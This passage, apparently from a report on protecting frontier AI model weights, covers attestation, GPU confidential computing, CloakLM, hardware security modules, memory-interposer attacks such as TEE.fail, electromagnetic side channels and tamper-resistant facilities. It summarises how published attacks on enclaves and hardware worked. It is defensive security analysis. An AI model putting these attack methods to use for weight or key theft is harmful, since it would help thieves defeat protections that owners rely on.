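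The key server must also encrypt the key so that only the machine it has just checked can decrypt it. Otherwise an attacker could pass the random number to a machine running the approved software, forward that machine's reply and receive the key. To prevent this, the approved software creates a new pair of keys, and the signed statement includes the public one. The key server encrypts its answer with that public key.

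Suppose an intruder replaces the bootloader with a version whose fingerprint is 43. The register runs through 17, 94 and 54 and ends at 93. The key server requires 84, so it sends nothing and the weights stay encrypted. If the intruder sends a recorded statement containing 84, the key server rejects it because it also contains an old random number.

Because there are only 97 possible values, the intruder could swap the last program for one with the fingerprint 19, which would bring the register back to 84. A 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a program that gives the right one.

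A routine update to the operating system changes the register's value just as an attack does. The company therefore has to calculate and approve a new value before each update, and withdraw the old one when somebody finds a flaw in the old software. This is manageable for a chatbot service but more of a burden on research machines, where people change the code all day.

### Keeping memory from the host

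A TPM does not hide anything in memory. Once the key server has released the key, the rented server decrypts the weights, and an administrator with enough privileges can copy them. An enclave is meant to prevent this.

Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, which are software versions of whole computers, under a controlling program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can ordinarily read each one's memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) turn one virtual machine into an enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. The hardware also detects tampering, including attempts to restore an old copy of the memory, and signs a measurement of the software at launch, much as a TPM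 does.

Most of the work of running a large model happens on accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, so the protection has to cover them as well as the processor. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the virtual machine checks a signed report from the GPU, and the two agree on encryption keys. The program inside the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in memory that the GPU can also reach, and the GPU retrieves and decrypts them. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted, and on newer systems the GPUs encrypt the data they exchange with each other. Someone who controls the host sees only encrypted data passing through.

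The GPU has to compute on unencrypted numbers. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in GPU memory, but Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say in *CloakLM* that confidential mode only controls who can read this memory and leaves its contents unencrypted. They say encrypting it would slow every step of the computation too much, because the chip constantly rereads the weights. If they are right, access control inside the GPU stops software on the host from reading the weights but may not stop someone who can probe the chip.

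### NVIDIA's chips and the cost of confidential mode

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and later made a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs generally available. The release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 580 list confidential computing support for the next generation, Blackwell, only on single GPUs. Asad and Grunseid used a later driver on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, where the links between the GPUs were also encrypted.

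The third generation, Vera Rubin, extends the enclave to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" with encryption on every path between them. It also offers attestation for sites with no outside connection, which would matter for an air-gapped network like the one in the draft SL5 standard. NVIDIA says on its product page that the rack is in full production. It lists confidential computing as unavailable on its older Grace CPU. Many Blackwell racks use Grace CPUs, so their owners cannot get the full protection that Asad and Grunseid tested with an Intel CPU.

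NVIDIA claims in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that its confidential mode keeps 98 per cent of normal performance. Measurements from outside NVIDIA vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested one Hopper GPU on a Google cloud server. That study and Asad and Grunseid's each ran the same tasks with confidential mode on and off. The table shows the share of normal output that each task lost in confidential mode.

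| Task | Hardware | Output lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, 7-billion-parameter model | 1 Hopper | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| Answering questions, 30-billion-parameter model | 1 Hopper | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Answering questions, ordinary software | 1 Blackwell | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering questions, adapted software | 1 Blackwell | Usually under 2%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
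| Long answers, 229-billion-parameter model | 4 Blackwell | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Long answers, same model | 8 Blackwell | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Short answers, same model | 8 Blackwell | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 Blackwell | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 Blackwell | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |

Some of these figures differ from the published ones. Wang and colleagues report drops of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for the first two rows, but they divide by the slower speed. Asad and Grunseid give the training slowdown as extra time per step, which comes to 13 and 24 per cent.

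The figure for ordinary software on a single Blackwell GPU is high because of how tokens are copied from the GPU to the processor. A language model produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to send each one back to the processor, which it normally does while computing the next. In confidential mode, the copy takes the encrypted route, and the software waits for it to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all the delay by giving the copying to a separate worker program.

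Sending a command to the GPU also took longer in confidential mode, 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands per step, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Programmers can reduce this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and then starting the whole sequence with a single command. In a simplified test, this cut the time for a confidential step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal time.

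Encrypting data between GPUs reduced the capacity of those links by 10 to 18 per cent, and software cannot remove this overhead. The effect on a user depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange a lot while processing a question and much less while writing the answer, so the overhead is relatively small for long answers. Asad and Grunseid halved the overhead by using four GPUs instead of eight, and kept 94 per cent of the output.

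Training depends more on this traffic because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step. Companies also train frontier models on thousands of GPUs, far more than eight. GPUs in different servers normally pass data straight to the network card, but confidential mode blocks this on the system Asad and Grunseid used. The data has to go through the processors at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU. They did not measure training across servers, so their 10 to 19 per cent is not an estimate of the overhead of protecting a frontier training run.

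Vera Rubin supports a new standard that could bring the network card inside the protected area and restore the shortcut. But Jain and colleagues note that the enclave ends at the edge of the rack. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 Vera Rubin racks, so a company would have to encrypt the traffic between them separately.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest in low figures, but they report bad results as well as good ones. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with secure boot switched off, which is fine for measuring speed but would leave a gap in the protection in a real deployment.

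### Protecting users' data and protecting weights

The same hardware can protect different secrets, depending on who checks the machine. A company that wants to protect its weights from a cloud operator checks the operator's machine before sending the key. If a user wants to keep a question private from an AI company, the user's phone has to check the company's machine.

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI was mainly concerned with the first case, though it also wanted to protect users' data. It called for accelerators with their own cryptographic identities, so that a company could encrypt weights for particular chips and keep them encrypted until they reached those chips. OpenAI was asking industry and researchers for such a system and did not claim to have one. NVIDIA has since built much of what OpenAI requested, and in *Confidential AI Solutions* it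 now advertises a version for frontier developers that want to run their models on other firms' infrastructure.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes Anthropic's research with Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, on protecting customer data and model weights. In the design, a customer's data stays encrypted until it reaches a trusted environment that runs only approved code. The same environment can also protect the weights. Anthropic presented this as research and did not announce that its whole service worked this way.

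Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, protects users' data when a request is too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts the request for servers that can show they are running software whose measurements Apple has published in a public log. Apple says the servers delete the data after answering and that its own administrators cannot look inside them. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, inside enclaves meant to keep users' data even from Google.

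Apple and Google own the weights, the servers and much of the hardware design, so neither service shows that a company can protect its weights on machines someone else operates. Users also have to rely on the company that built the root of trust, which in these cases is largely the company they want to keep away from their data. The hardened servers probably make the weights harder to steal as a side benefit.

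The two aims can conflict. Apple publishes its server software so that outsiders can check what the approved measurements stand for. A frontier company that did this with all its code would reveal some of the secrets it wants to protect. If the company is checking machines only for its own purposes, it can keep the code private.

### What the draft SL5 standard asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect weights even when an attacker has complete control of the host. In their design, the weights stay encrypted from their source to the accelerator, and only the accelerator decrypts them. It must cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before it starts decrypting, and encrypt any results before it restores that access. The host cannot override these rules, whatever privileges it has.

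To keep data from the machine's operator, the accelerator needs its own root of trust, a secret identity that the manufacturer builds into the hardware, and a store for keys that the host cannot reach. It must encrypt traffic to other accelerators and reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. It must apply the same signature check to the small programs that carry out a model's calculations, which the host can supply freely on an ordinary system. A company would test a sample of the chips before accepting a delivery, for instance by trying to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware.

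Blackwell meets some of these requirements. It can attest to its own state and encrypt the links between GPUs, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that its memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave in the processor. The encryption that Asad and Grunseid describe, for example, runs on the processor, inside the virtual machine, so the weights are readable there before they reach the GPU. An attacker who finds a flaw in Intel's enclave could take them without finding one in NVIDIA's chip. The draft also calls for protection against physical tampering wherever data is readable, a protection that commercial makers leave out of their security claims.

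The draft describes a further problem, which it calls a composition attack, that no commercial accelerator yet solves. Suppose a company approves two small programs, one that copies data from one part of memory to another and one that returns a finished answer to the host. Each is harmless by itself, but an attacker who controls the host could run the first to copy some weights into the place where answers go, then run the second to collect them, using only code with a valid signature.

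One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept only an approved sequence of operations. Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, which does this and also removes the need to trust the processor. Another is for programmers to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. This would not require new chips, but it would make the software more complicated. It is also unclear whether either remedy suits training or research into how models work internally, since that research involves extracting the kind of data the rules would block.

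Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Vera Rubin makes the enclave bigger and closes the gap left by Grace by including NVIDIA's own processors. But the enclave still spans processors and GPUs, and NVIDIA's account does not suggest that the GPUs could protect the weights if the processor's part of the enclave failed.

### CloakLM: scrambling the layout of memory

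Companies that cannot use confidential mode on all their machines may want a software method that works on ordinary GPUs, such as CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published in June 2026. CloakLM tries to make a stolen copy of the GPU's memory too jumbled to use, without encrypting the weights.

Software for running language models normally stores weights in large continuous blocks, in the order of the model's layers, so an attacker who copies them can work out where each layer begins and reconstruct the model. Jain and colleagues built on two earlier attacks that exploit this. In TunnelS, another computer with a modified driver reads a GPU's memory while the connection to it is idle. In Hermes, a device on the connection between processor and GPU records the weights as they pass.

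CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages. The software that runs the model can still find everything because the system translates the addresses it uses into the new locations. CloakLM can also reshuffle the pages from time to time, and it fills the connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying the memory.

Jain and colleagues first attacked an unprotected system and reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. The meaningless traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. They had no recording device for the second attack, so they simulated one. This attack recovered an unprotected image classifier completely, but the copy stolen from the protected system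 was no more accurate than random guessing. The classifier was far smaller and simpler than a language model.

The method needed about 300 lines of code, and the researchers measured no slowdown in answers when they reshuffled memory once every 1,500 steps. Each shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Loading a model takes an extra 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or about 37 minutes for two terabytes over a single connection, though many GPUs loading at once would take less.

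CloakLM is a poor substitute for an enclave because it assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy. Anyone who controls them can look up where each page is, so CloakLM does nothing against a dishonest operator or an intruder with administrator privileges, the main threats that enclaves are meant to stop. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using CloakLM alongside confidential computing. It might help protect the weights that confidential mode leaves readable in GPU memory.

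Scrambling might also not hold up for long against an attacker who had studied it. The test attack tried different page orders until the model gave a correct answer. This had no realistic chance of working, because 64 megabytes make 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. But an attacker who could tell from the numbers alone whether one page follows another would need at most 992 comparisons. Jain and colleagues did not test an attack like this, and they accept that determined attackers may eventually get around their defence. The extra traffic does not prevent theft either. At 48 gigabytes in eight minutes, two terabytes would take under six hours.

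### What attestation cannot show

In the worked example, the key server could use the number 84 to check that the machine had loaded four particular files, but not whether those files were secure. If the program that runs the model has a flaw in how it handles very long questions, every machine running it will still pass the check. An attacker can then send such a question, take control of the program and read the weights from inside the enclave. The register stays at 84 because it records only what the machine loaded.

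An enclave can make this kind of attack harder to notice. It keeps out the operator's security staff along with everyone else, and NVIDIA's confidential mode disables some tools for observing the GPU's activity because they could leak protected data. Thiergart and colleagues ask for repeated attestation, with records that nobody can secretly alter. This would catch unapproved software if the measurements covered it, but not an attacker exploiting a flaw in approved software.

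Attestation also cannot show that code is free of malicious changes. An engineer might add a few lines that hide a little of the weights in each answer, and get a hurried colleague to approve the change. The company would then calculate the new code's measurement itself and give it to the key server. Careful review makes this harder, and an outbound limit (a cap on how much data can leave) would restrict how much the engineer could take. Attestation helps mainly by ensuring that the code people reviewed is the code that runs, so an attacker has to get past the reviewers.

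All of this depends on the root of trust's keys staying secret. In 2018 Van Bulck and colleagues used an attack called *Foreshadow* to read data from SGX, an earlier type of Intel enclave, using only software. They also extracted the keys SGX used for attestation. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected computer pass for a genuine enclave, and a key server would send it the weights. Intel issued fixes, but customers had been relying on a false guarantee, and they could not have discovered this by checking the measurements.

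### Can hardware shut out software attacks?

Current evidence does not show that enclaves would stop a state that controls the host's operating system and hypervisor and can send the accelerator any command, even if it cannot touch the hardware. The performance studies assume that enclaves are secure, and *Foreshadow* showed that a widely used design can fail. Physical attacks on enclaves are a separate problem with their own remedies.

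A fair test would give outside teams exactly those powers over a machine holding dummy weights, and pay them well for getting any of the weights out. This would be much cheaper than staging a complete espionage operation, so a company or government could repeat it many times. One success would show that the design needed work. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, 59 independent teams would all fail slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, so 59 failures would be reasonable evidence that such attempts succeed less than once in twenty. They would be little evidence of how a state agency with better tools than any of the teams would fare.

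Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain security property, could go further than testing. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it ninth in importance. It is more realistic for a small piece of firmware than for everything that now runs inside a confidential virtual machine, which is one reason to move the protection into the accelerator. But a proof applies to a description of the chip, and the chip may behave differently. *Foreshadow* worked because Intel's processors briefly used data that the specification for programmers said they should never access.

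The machine under test would also have to do the work that a frontier company needs. A server that runs one fixed model can operate with a small amount of approved code and a few permitted operations, so software attacks are most likely to fail there. On a research cluster, people run new code every day and want to examine the model's internals. A company could pass the test on the servers that run its public chatbot and still have the same weights stolen from its research cluster.

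## Tamper-resistant devices and attackers with physical access

A device that uses a secret must store it physically, usually as electric charges in a memory chip. Somebody with the device, good instruments and unlimited time can probably measure those charges. Designers of secure hardware therefore try to make extraction cost more than the secret is worth, or to destroy the secret before an attacker reaches it. They rarely promise that extraction is impossible.

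A device has tamper evidence if its owner can see afterwards that someone opened it, for example because a seal has torn. Tamper resistance makes the device harder to open, with a strong case or hard resin around the circuits. A device with tamper response detects the attack and erases its secrets. Tamper evidence alone comes too late to protect weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. It is more useful on a new machine, where a broken seal may warn the owner not to load any weights.

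### How a key device erases its secrets

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small hardened computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. Banks use HSMs to check customers' PINs. An AI company could use one to hold the key to its stored weights, or the key it uses to sign approved software.

In the best-protected HSMs, a mesh of very fine conductors surrounds the circuits. A small current runs through the mesh, and drilling or cutting disturbs the current. A monitoring circuit then wipes the master key, which it keeps in memory that needs constant power. A battery keeps this circuit running while the device is unplugged. The device encrypts everything else it stores with the master key, so it only has to wipe a few dozen bytes, which takes a tiny fraction of a second.

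The American government grades such devices under the FIPS 140-3 standard, which has four levels. The standard also covers areas such as software and login, and a device's overall rating is its lowest rating in any area. The table lists the main physical requirements.

| Level | Physical protection | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Open the device unnoticed |
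| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show damage | Take the keys, if he does not mind the owner finding out |
| 3 | A strong case, and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover or door | Try to get in elsewhere, for instance by drilling through a wall |
| 4 | Sensors on all sides that erase the keys even when the device is unplugged, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages | Look for a method that the sensors miss, or attack through the device's normal commands |

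The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires the machines that encrypt traffic between sites to reach at least Level 3 on this scale. That is a modest requirement for a standard that assumes an attacker with a billion-dollar budget, but these machines would also sit inside guarded rooms.

### The IBM 4758

In 1998 the IBM 4758, a computer on a plug-in card, became the first device to earn the top rating under an earlier version of the standard. IBM wrapped the circuits in a sensing mesh and sealed them in resin. It made the mesh's conductors from a material similar to the resin, so that an attacker could not easily dissolve the resin and leave the conductors intact. Other sensors detected X-rays, unusual voltages and low temperatures. A chilled memory chip keeps its contents for a while after losing power, which could give an attacker time to read a key that should have been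 erased.

In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted the card's valuable keys without breaching any of these defences. They attacked the software that banks ran on the card, which accepted commands to create keys, combine them and export one key encrypted under another. Each command was reasonable by itself, but together they let an insider with one particular permission export the bank's keys encrypted under a key he could work out.

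The insider could work it out because the software still accepted an old type of key, DES, which has 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible values. Searching through all of them was expensive in 2001, but he could make the card create thousands of such keys and encrypt the same known text with each. Every guess then tested all the keys at once. With 10,000 keys, he would expect to find one after about 7 trillion guesses. Bond and Clayton needed about 20 minutes with the card, then two days of searching with a $995 circuit board. IBM changed the software the following year.

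In 2003, Bond and Piotr Zieliński published another Cambridge attack, this one on HSMs that checked PINs. A bank programmer could alter a table that the HSM used in the check and learn something about the PIN from each answer. Finding a four-digit PIN took about 15 attempts, instead of the average of 5,000 that the designers had intended.

An HSM guarding the key to a model's weights could fail in the same way. If it decrypts the weights for any server that sends a correctly formed request, a thief will try to send such a request. The composition attack on accelerators, in which an attacker combines approved programs to move weights out, is a modern version of Bond and Clayton's method.

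### The memory attacks of 2025

Ordinary server processors have no sensing mesh, and their memory sits on removable modules. An enclave's data is encrypted in that memory, but it travels to and from the processor along exposed metal contacts. In 2025, academic teams published three attacks (WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail) that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

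All three teams exploited the same weakness in the encryption. An enclave in a current server processor always encrypts the same value at the same memory address the same way, so an observer cannot read the value directly but can recognise it when it recurs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) call this a step backwards in *TEE.fail*. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the variation to protect up to a terabyte.

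| Attack | Type of memory | Equipment cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX, including its attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, whose protected memory the team could read and alter, and attestation on AMD's SEV |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX attestation, secrets inside AMD SEV-SNP, and the assurance that NVIDIA attestation gives |

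The cost estimate for WireTap is from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, which estimates that the equipment for the two DDR4 attacks costs $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, gives the figure of under €50. Researchers had previously estimated that equipment for observing memory traffic cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

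TEE.fail matters most for AI companies because it works on recent servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine by observing a single signing operation. They also had to modify the machine's operating system, which a dishonest operator can do. On AMD's latest processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide such a machine's encrypted memory from the host, but it didn't prevent the attack because it only blocks access by software, and the attackers used a physical probe.

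The attackers combined a forged Intel attestation with a genuine NVIDIA one from a different computer. They then ran GPU programs with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check, without breaking into an NVIDIA chip.

A thief could use a stolen Intel key, like the keys that *Foreshadow* exposed, to make an unprotected computer pass for an enclave and obtain a model's weights from the company's key server. The thief can extract the key from a server bought for the purpose, without entering the company's data centre. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel machine, the thief needs to compromise only one, wherever it is.

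### The manufacturers' reply and the checks added in 2026

The processor makers do not consider these attacks failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) gives the same reason and lists the affected processors, including recent Xeons up to the Xeon 6. In response to the two earlier attacks, Intel pointed out that it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It also recommended an optional integrity check, available on newer processors, against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect memory addresses. The check would probably not stop TEE.fail, which only needs to observe memory traffic.

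The makers published these limits, but they remove much of the reason for renting a machine with an enclave. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes enclaves as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. A customer who has to trust the operator to keep people away from the memory slots has lost part of that separation. These limits matter less to an AI company that runs its own guarded data centre.

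A proper fix requires new hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it cannot change the memory encryption in current processors with an update. In *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), Sakurai still thought it unrealistic to wait for such hardware, partly because Intel had dropped the stronger encryption for performance reasons.

Sakurai suggests checking who manages a machine. Each processor of the main types has a unique identity number, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate. A data centre's operator signs a list of its processors' numbers, and a key server accepts a machine only if its attestation is valid and its processor's number is on the list. A thief who has extracted the attestation key from his own server fails the second check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a processor that is not on the list. The extra check took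 about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but Intel's covers only its own enclaves, and AMD's is intended for cloud providers. Sakurai, who works for a company with a confidential computing laboratory, has published the software. His design covers processors but not GPUs, which would need an equivalent because Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from another machine.

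A list of approved machines does not help if an attacker can physically reach one of them. Sakurai does not cover intruders in the data centre or hardware altered before delivery. Software attacks can also defeat such a list. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how its researchers extracted the root attestation secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors using only software. Anyone who did this to a processor on the list could impersonate it from elsewhere without the building's guards noticing.

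### Power use and radio emissions

A chip uses slightly different amounts of power depending on the numbers it is processing, and the changing currents give off weak radio waves. An attacker who measures the power or the radio waves can learn something about the numbers. To find a weight, he takes each possible value, predicts how the signal would vary over a series of known inputs, and keeps the value whose prediction best fits his recordings. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, but the signal is so faint that he needs a great many recordings.

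In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this method on a small NVIDIA GPU with a probe placed directly over the chip. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. Their attack needed 100,000 recordings on average, compared with millions for an earlier attack. They were also the first to attack the specialised circuits that large language models use for most of their arithmetic.

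They then pointed an antenna at a gaming GPU running a language model with about a billion weights. From a metre away, through glass, they could count the tokens it produced and detect traces of individual weights. But when they tried to recover a weight, they assumed they already knew the previous seven, and they needed two million recordings. Horvath and colleagues say attackers could not yet make practical use of this signal.

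The method scales badly to a frontier model. Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker who doesn't know the neighbouring weights would have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each 16-bit weight. Two terabytes hold a trillion such weights, so the attacker would have to test up to around 10²⁵ combinations in total, each against many recordings. A company that has lightly adapted a public model is more exposed, because a thief needs only the small set of weights the company changed.

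Keys are a much better target than the weights themselves. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and if it unlocks the stored weights, the thief doesn't have to recover them one by one. Timing attacks may also reveal ideas. Jain and colleagues consider these attacks weak because they reveal only general properties such as a model's size or architecture, but an unpublished architecture may be one of the secrets a company most wants to keep.

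Metal shielding works well against a distant antenna. A closed conducting box blocks radio waves, and manufacturers of high-grade shielded enclosures commonly quote a reduction of 100 decibels, so one ten-billionth of the power gets through. Because radio power falls with the square of distance, a receiver one metre from such a box would pick up about as much power as a receiver 100 kilometres from an unshielded chip.

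Builders also have to protect every opening in the room. Filters on the power cables remove the small variations in current that an attacker could measure outside. Air passes through panels of narrow metal tubes that block radio waves up to a certain frequency, and data travels over optical fibre instead of copper. None of this helps against a technician who opens the cabinet and holds a probe over the chip. For that case, Horvath and colleagues recommend changing the computation, for example by mixing in random numbers or shuffling the order of operations. They do not measure how much this would slow a large model.

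### Rooms built to ICD 705

American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in rooms that meet Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). Thiergart and colleagues base the building rules in the draft SL5 standard on this directive. Any computer with a network path to protected information, including a researcher's terminal in a city office, must be in a Red Zone. Black Zones may be in the same building, but their computers must not have such a path.

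The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing that people outside can't overhear conversations. The draft prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block light and radio signals. The room needs radio shielding and its own power filtering, and the draft bans wireless equipment. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Machines that hold weights also need shielded racks that meet an NSA specification.

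Guards must respond to motion detectors and entrance sensors within five minutes if sensitive material is left in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A company cannot lock a running model in a safe, so the five-minute rule seems more suitable for a data hall. Five minutes could still be enough for an intruder to fit a small device or remove a component, which is a reason to build tamper response into the machines as well.

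The rules fit offices better than data centres. Agencies wrote them mainly for rooms where people read, talk and use computers, whereas a large data hall needs a lot of power and cooling from outside. Thiergart and colleagues expect that SL5 may require a new version of ICD 705 with additions for AI. They also say that a company worried only about theft of weights and keys could adopt fewer of the rules than one that also fears sabotage or the loss of ideas. Soundproofing, for example, does little to prevent theft of weights.

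In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further than the draft, arguing that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a state's highest-priority operations. He proposes starting with small government pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them from scratch.

### From a key device to a 100-kilowatt rack

The draft SL5 standard calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data. Hardware security modules (HSMs) provide this protection, but they hold only a few keys, use little power and are never repaired. A modern AI rack has 72 GPUs, draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs regular maintenance.

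Heat is the first difficulty. The resin around an HSM traps heat, which is acceptable for a card that uses a few tens of watts. A 100-kilowatt rack needs about 2.4 litres of cooling water per second if the water warms by 10 degrees. The water pipes, thick power cables and hundreds of data connections have to pass through any protective mesh, and each opening needs its own sensor or barrier.

Repairs are probably a bigger problem. An owner usually replaces a broken HSM and loads the keys onto a new one from a backup. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted a training run on 16,384 GPUs about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a rack of 72 would have six or seven such faults a year. Some need only a restart, but others require a technician to open the rack. If the alarm is off during the repair, that is an attacker's best time to plant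 a device. If it stays on, the rack has to erase its memory before every repair and attest to its hardware again afterwards.

Larger clusters also have more false alarms. Suppose each rack has one every ten years, which would be a good rate for a sensor surrounded by pumps and vibrating machinery. A cluster of 139 racks, enough for 10,000 GPUs, would then have about 14 a year. Each one would stop any training run that uses the whole cluster and force it to restart from its last saved state. The company would not lose its weights, since it can keep encrypted copies elsewhere.

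Erasing the data should take little time or energy. NVIDIA's H100 can write to its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, so in principle it could overwrite all 80 gigabytes in 24 milliseconds. At full power this would use about 17 joules, which a capacitor can store in case the attacker cuts the electricity first. But the chip has to be working properly when the device detects tampering, so an attacker who can crash it beforehand may find the weights still in memory.

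Sealing each accelerator would make more sense than sealing the whole rack. The main memory of a data-centre GPU is in the same package as the processor, so an interposer like those of 2025 has no slot to fit into. If the accelerator also encrypts everything that leaves the package, as the draft requires, the sensors have to cover only an area about the size of a hand. Technicians could change cables, pumps and power supplies without setting off the alarm, and replace a faulty accelerator as a sealed unit. Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of mechanism to each company's assessment of its risks. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a sensing mesh can surround a chip that gives off a kilowatt of heat and still work reliably for years.

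Some of the necessary knowledge may already exist in secret. Nevo says the American government has been reluctant to share some of its anti-tamper technology. He wants the government to license or release what it can, so that chip makers can include the technology in ordinary designs.

### Tampering before delivery

An attacker may find it easier to alter a machine before it reaches the guarded room. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden describes how the agency's staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the packages on to the customers. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers consider tampering with memory modules during manufacture or shipping a realistic route for their device, alongside dishonest cloud employees and technicians.

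Tamper response can protect a device during shipping. IBM installed a secret identity key in each 4758 and switched on the sensors before the card left the factory. If someone opened the card on the way, it erased the key and could no longer prove to the customer that it was genuine. An accelerator with its own battery and sensors could do the same. This would not detect changes made before the factory installed the key, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a hardware backdoor built into a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

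They therefore want chip makers to use anti-tamper methods from the design stage. Customers would examine critical components with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. Nevo wants the government to map the routes AI hardware travels, including the points where someone could tamper with it. Moving production to the United States would remove some of these points, but in her talk *Security* Thiergart said there was no time for that, so other controls would have to compensate.

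Checking a sample gives good protection only against widespread tampering. If an attacker has altered 1 per cent of 10,000 accelerators, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one has been altered, the chance is 3 per cent. One may be enough, because a single rack can hold a complete copy of a model and the altered accelerator could leak the keys it shares with the others. A company defending against a state would have to inspect every accelerator that will handle weights, or buy them without the attacker knowing which ones it will receive.

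### What a physical test would have to show

An independent laboratory would need to buy accelerators through normal channels, so that the maker could not choose the samples. It would then load them with dummy weights and keys. It should give its testers the full design documents, since a state attacker may have stolen them. The testers would attack the hardware while it was running at full power, under repair, and switched off in its shipping crate. They would probe the connections, open the chip packages, record emissions at close range, and disturb the temperature and voltage.

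To pass, the accelerator would have to erase its secrets before any tester could read them, even if the tester had first cut the power or cooled the chip. The testers would also extract the keys from one accelerator by any means, even if that destroyed it, to find out whether those keys helped them impersonate a different one. The TEE.fail attack would have counted as a failure in this second test, because an attacker could use a key from one server to vouch for any computer unless the customer also checked the server's identity. A separate trial of several months in a working data centre would measure false alarms and show whether technicians could do their jobs without switching off the sensors.

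The laboratory should publish whether the product passed and the cost of the cheapest attack that worked. The price of observing memory traffic fell from an estimated $170,000 to under $1,000 because somebody tried to do it cheaply, and a certificate based on the old estimate would have misled customers. If all the attacks failed, the laboratory could report how much money and time its testers had spent. A million dollars and six months of failed attempts would be good evidence that the product could resist a criminal syndicate, but weaker evidence that it could resist a top-priority state operation, which has up to a thousand times that budget.

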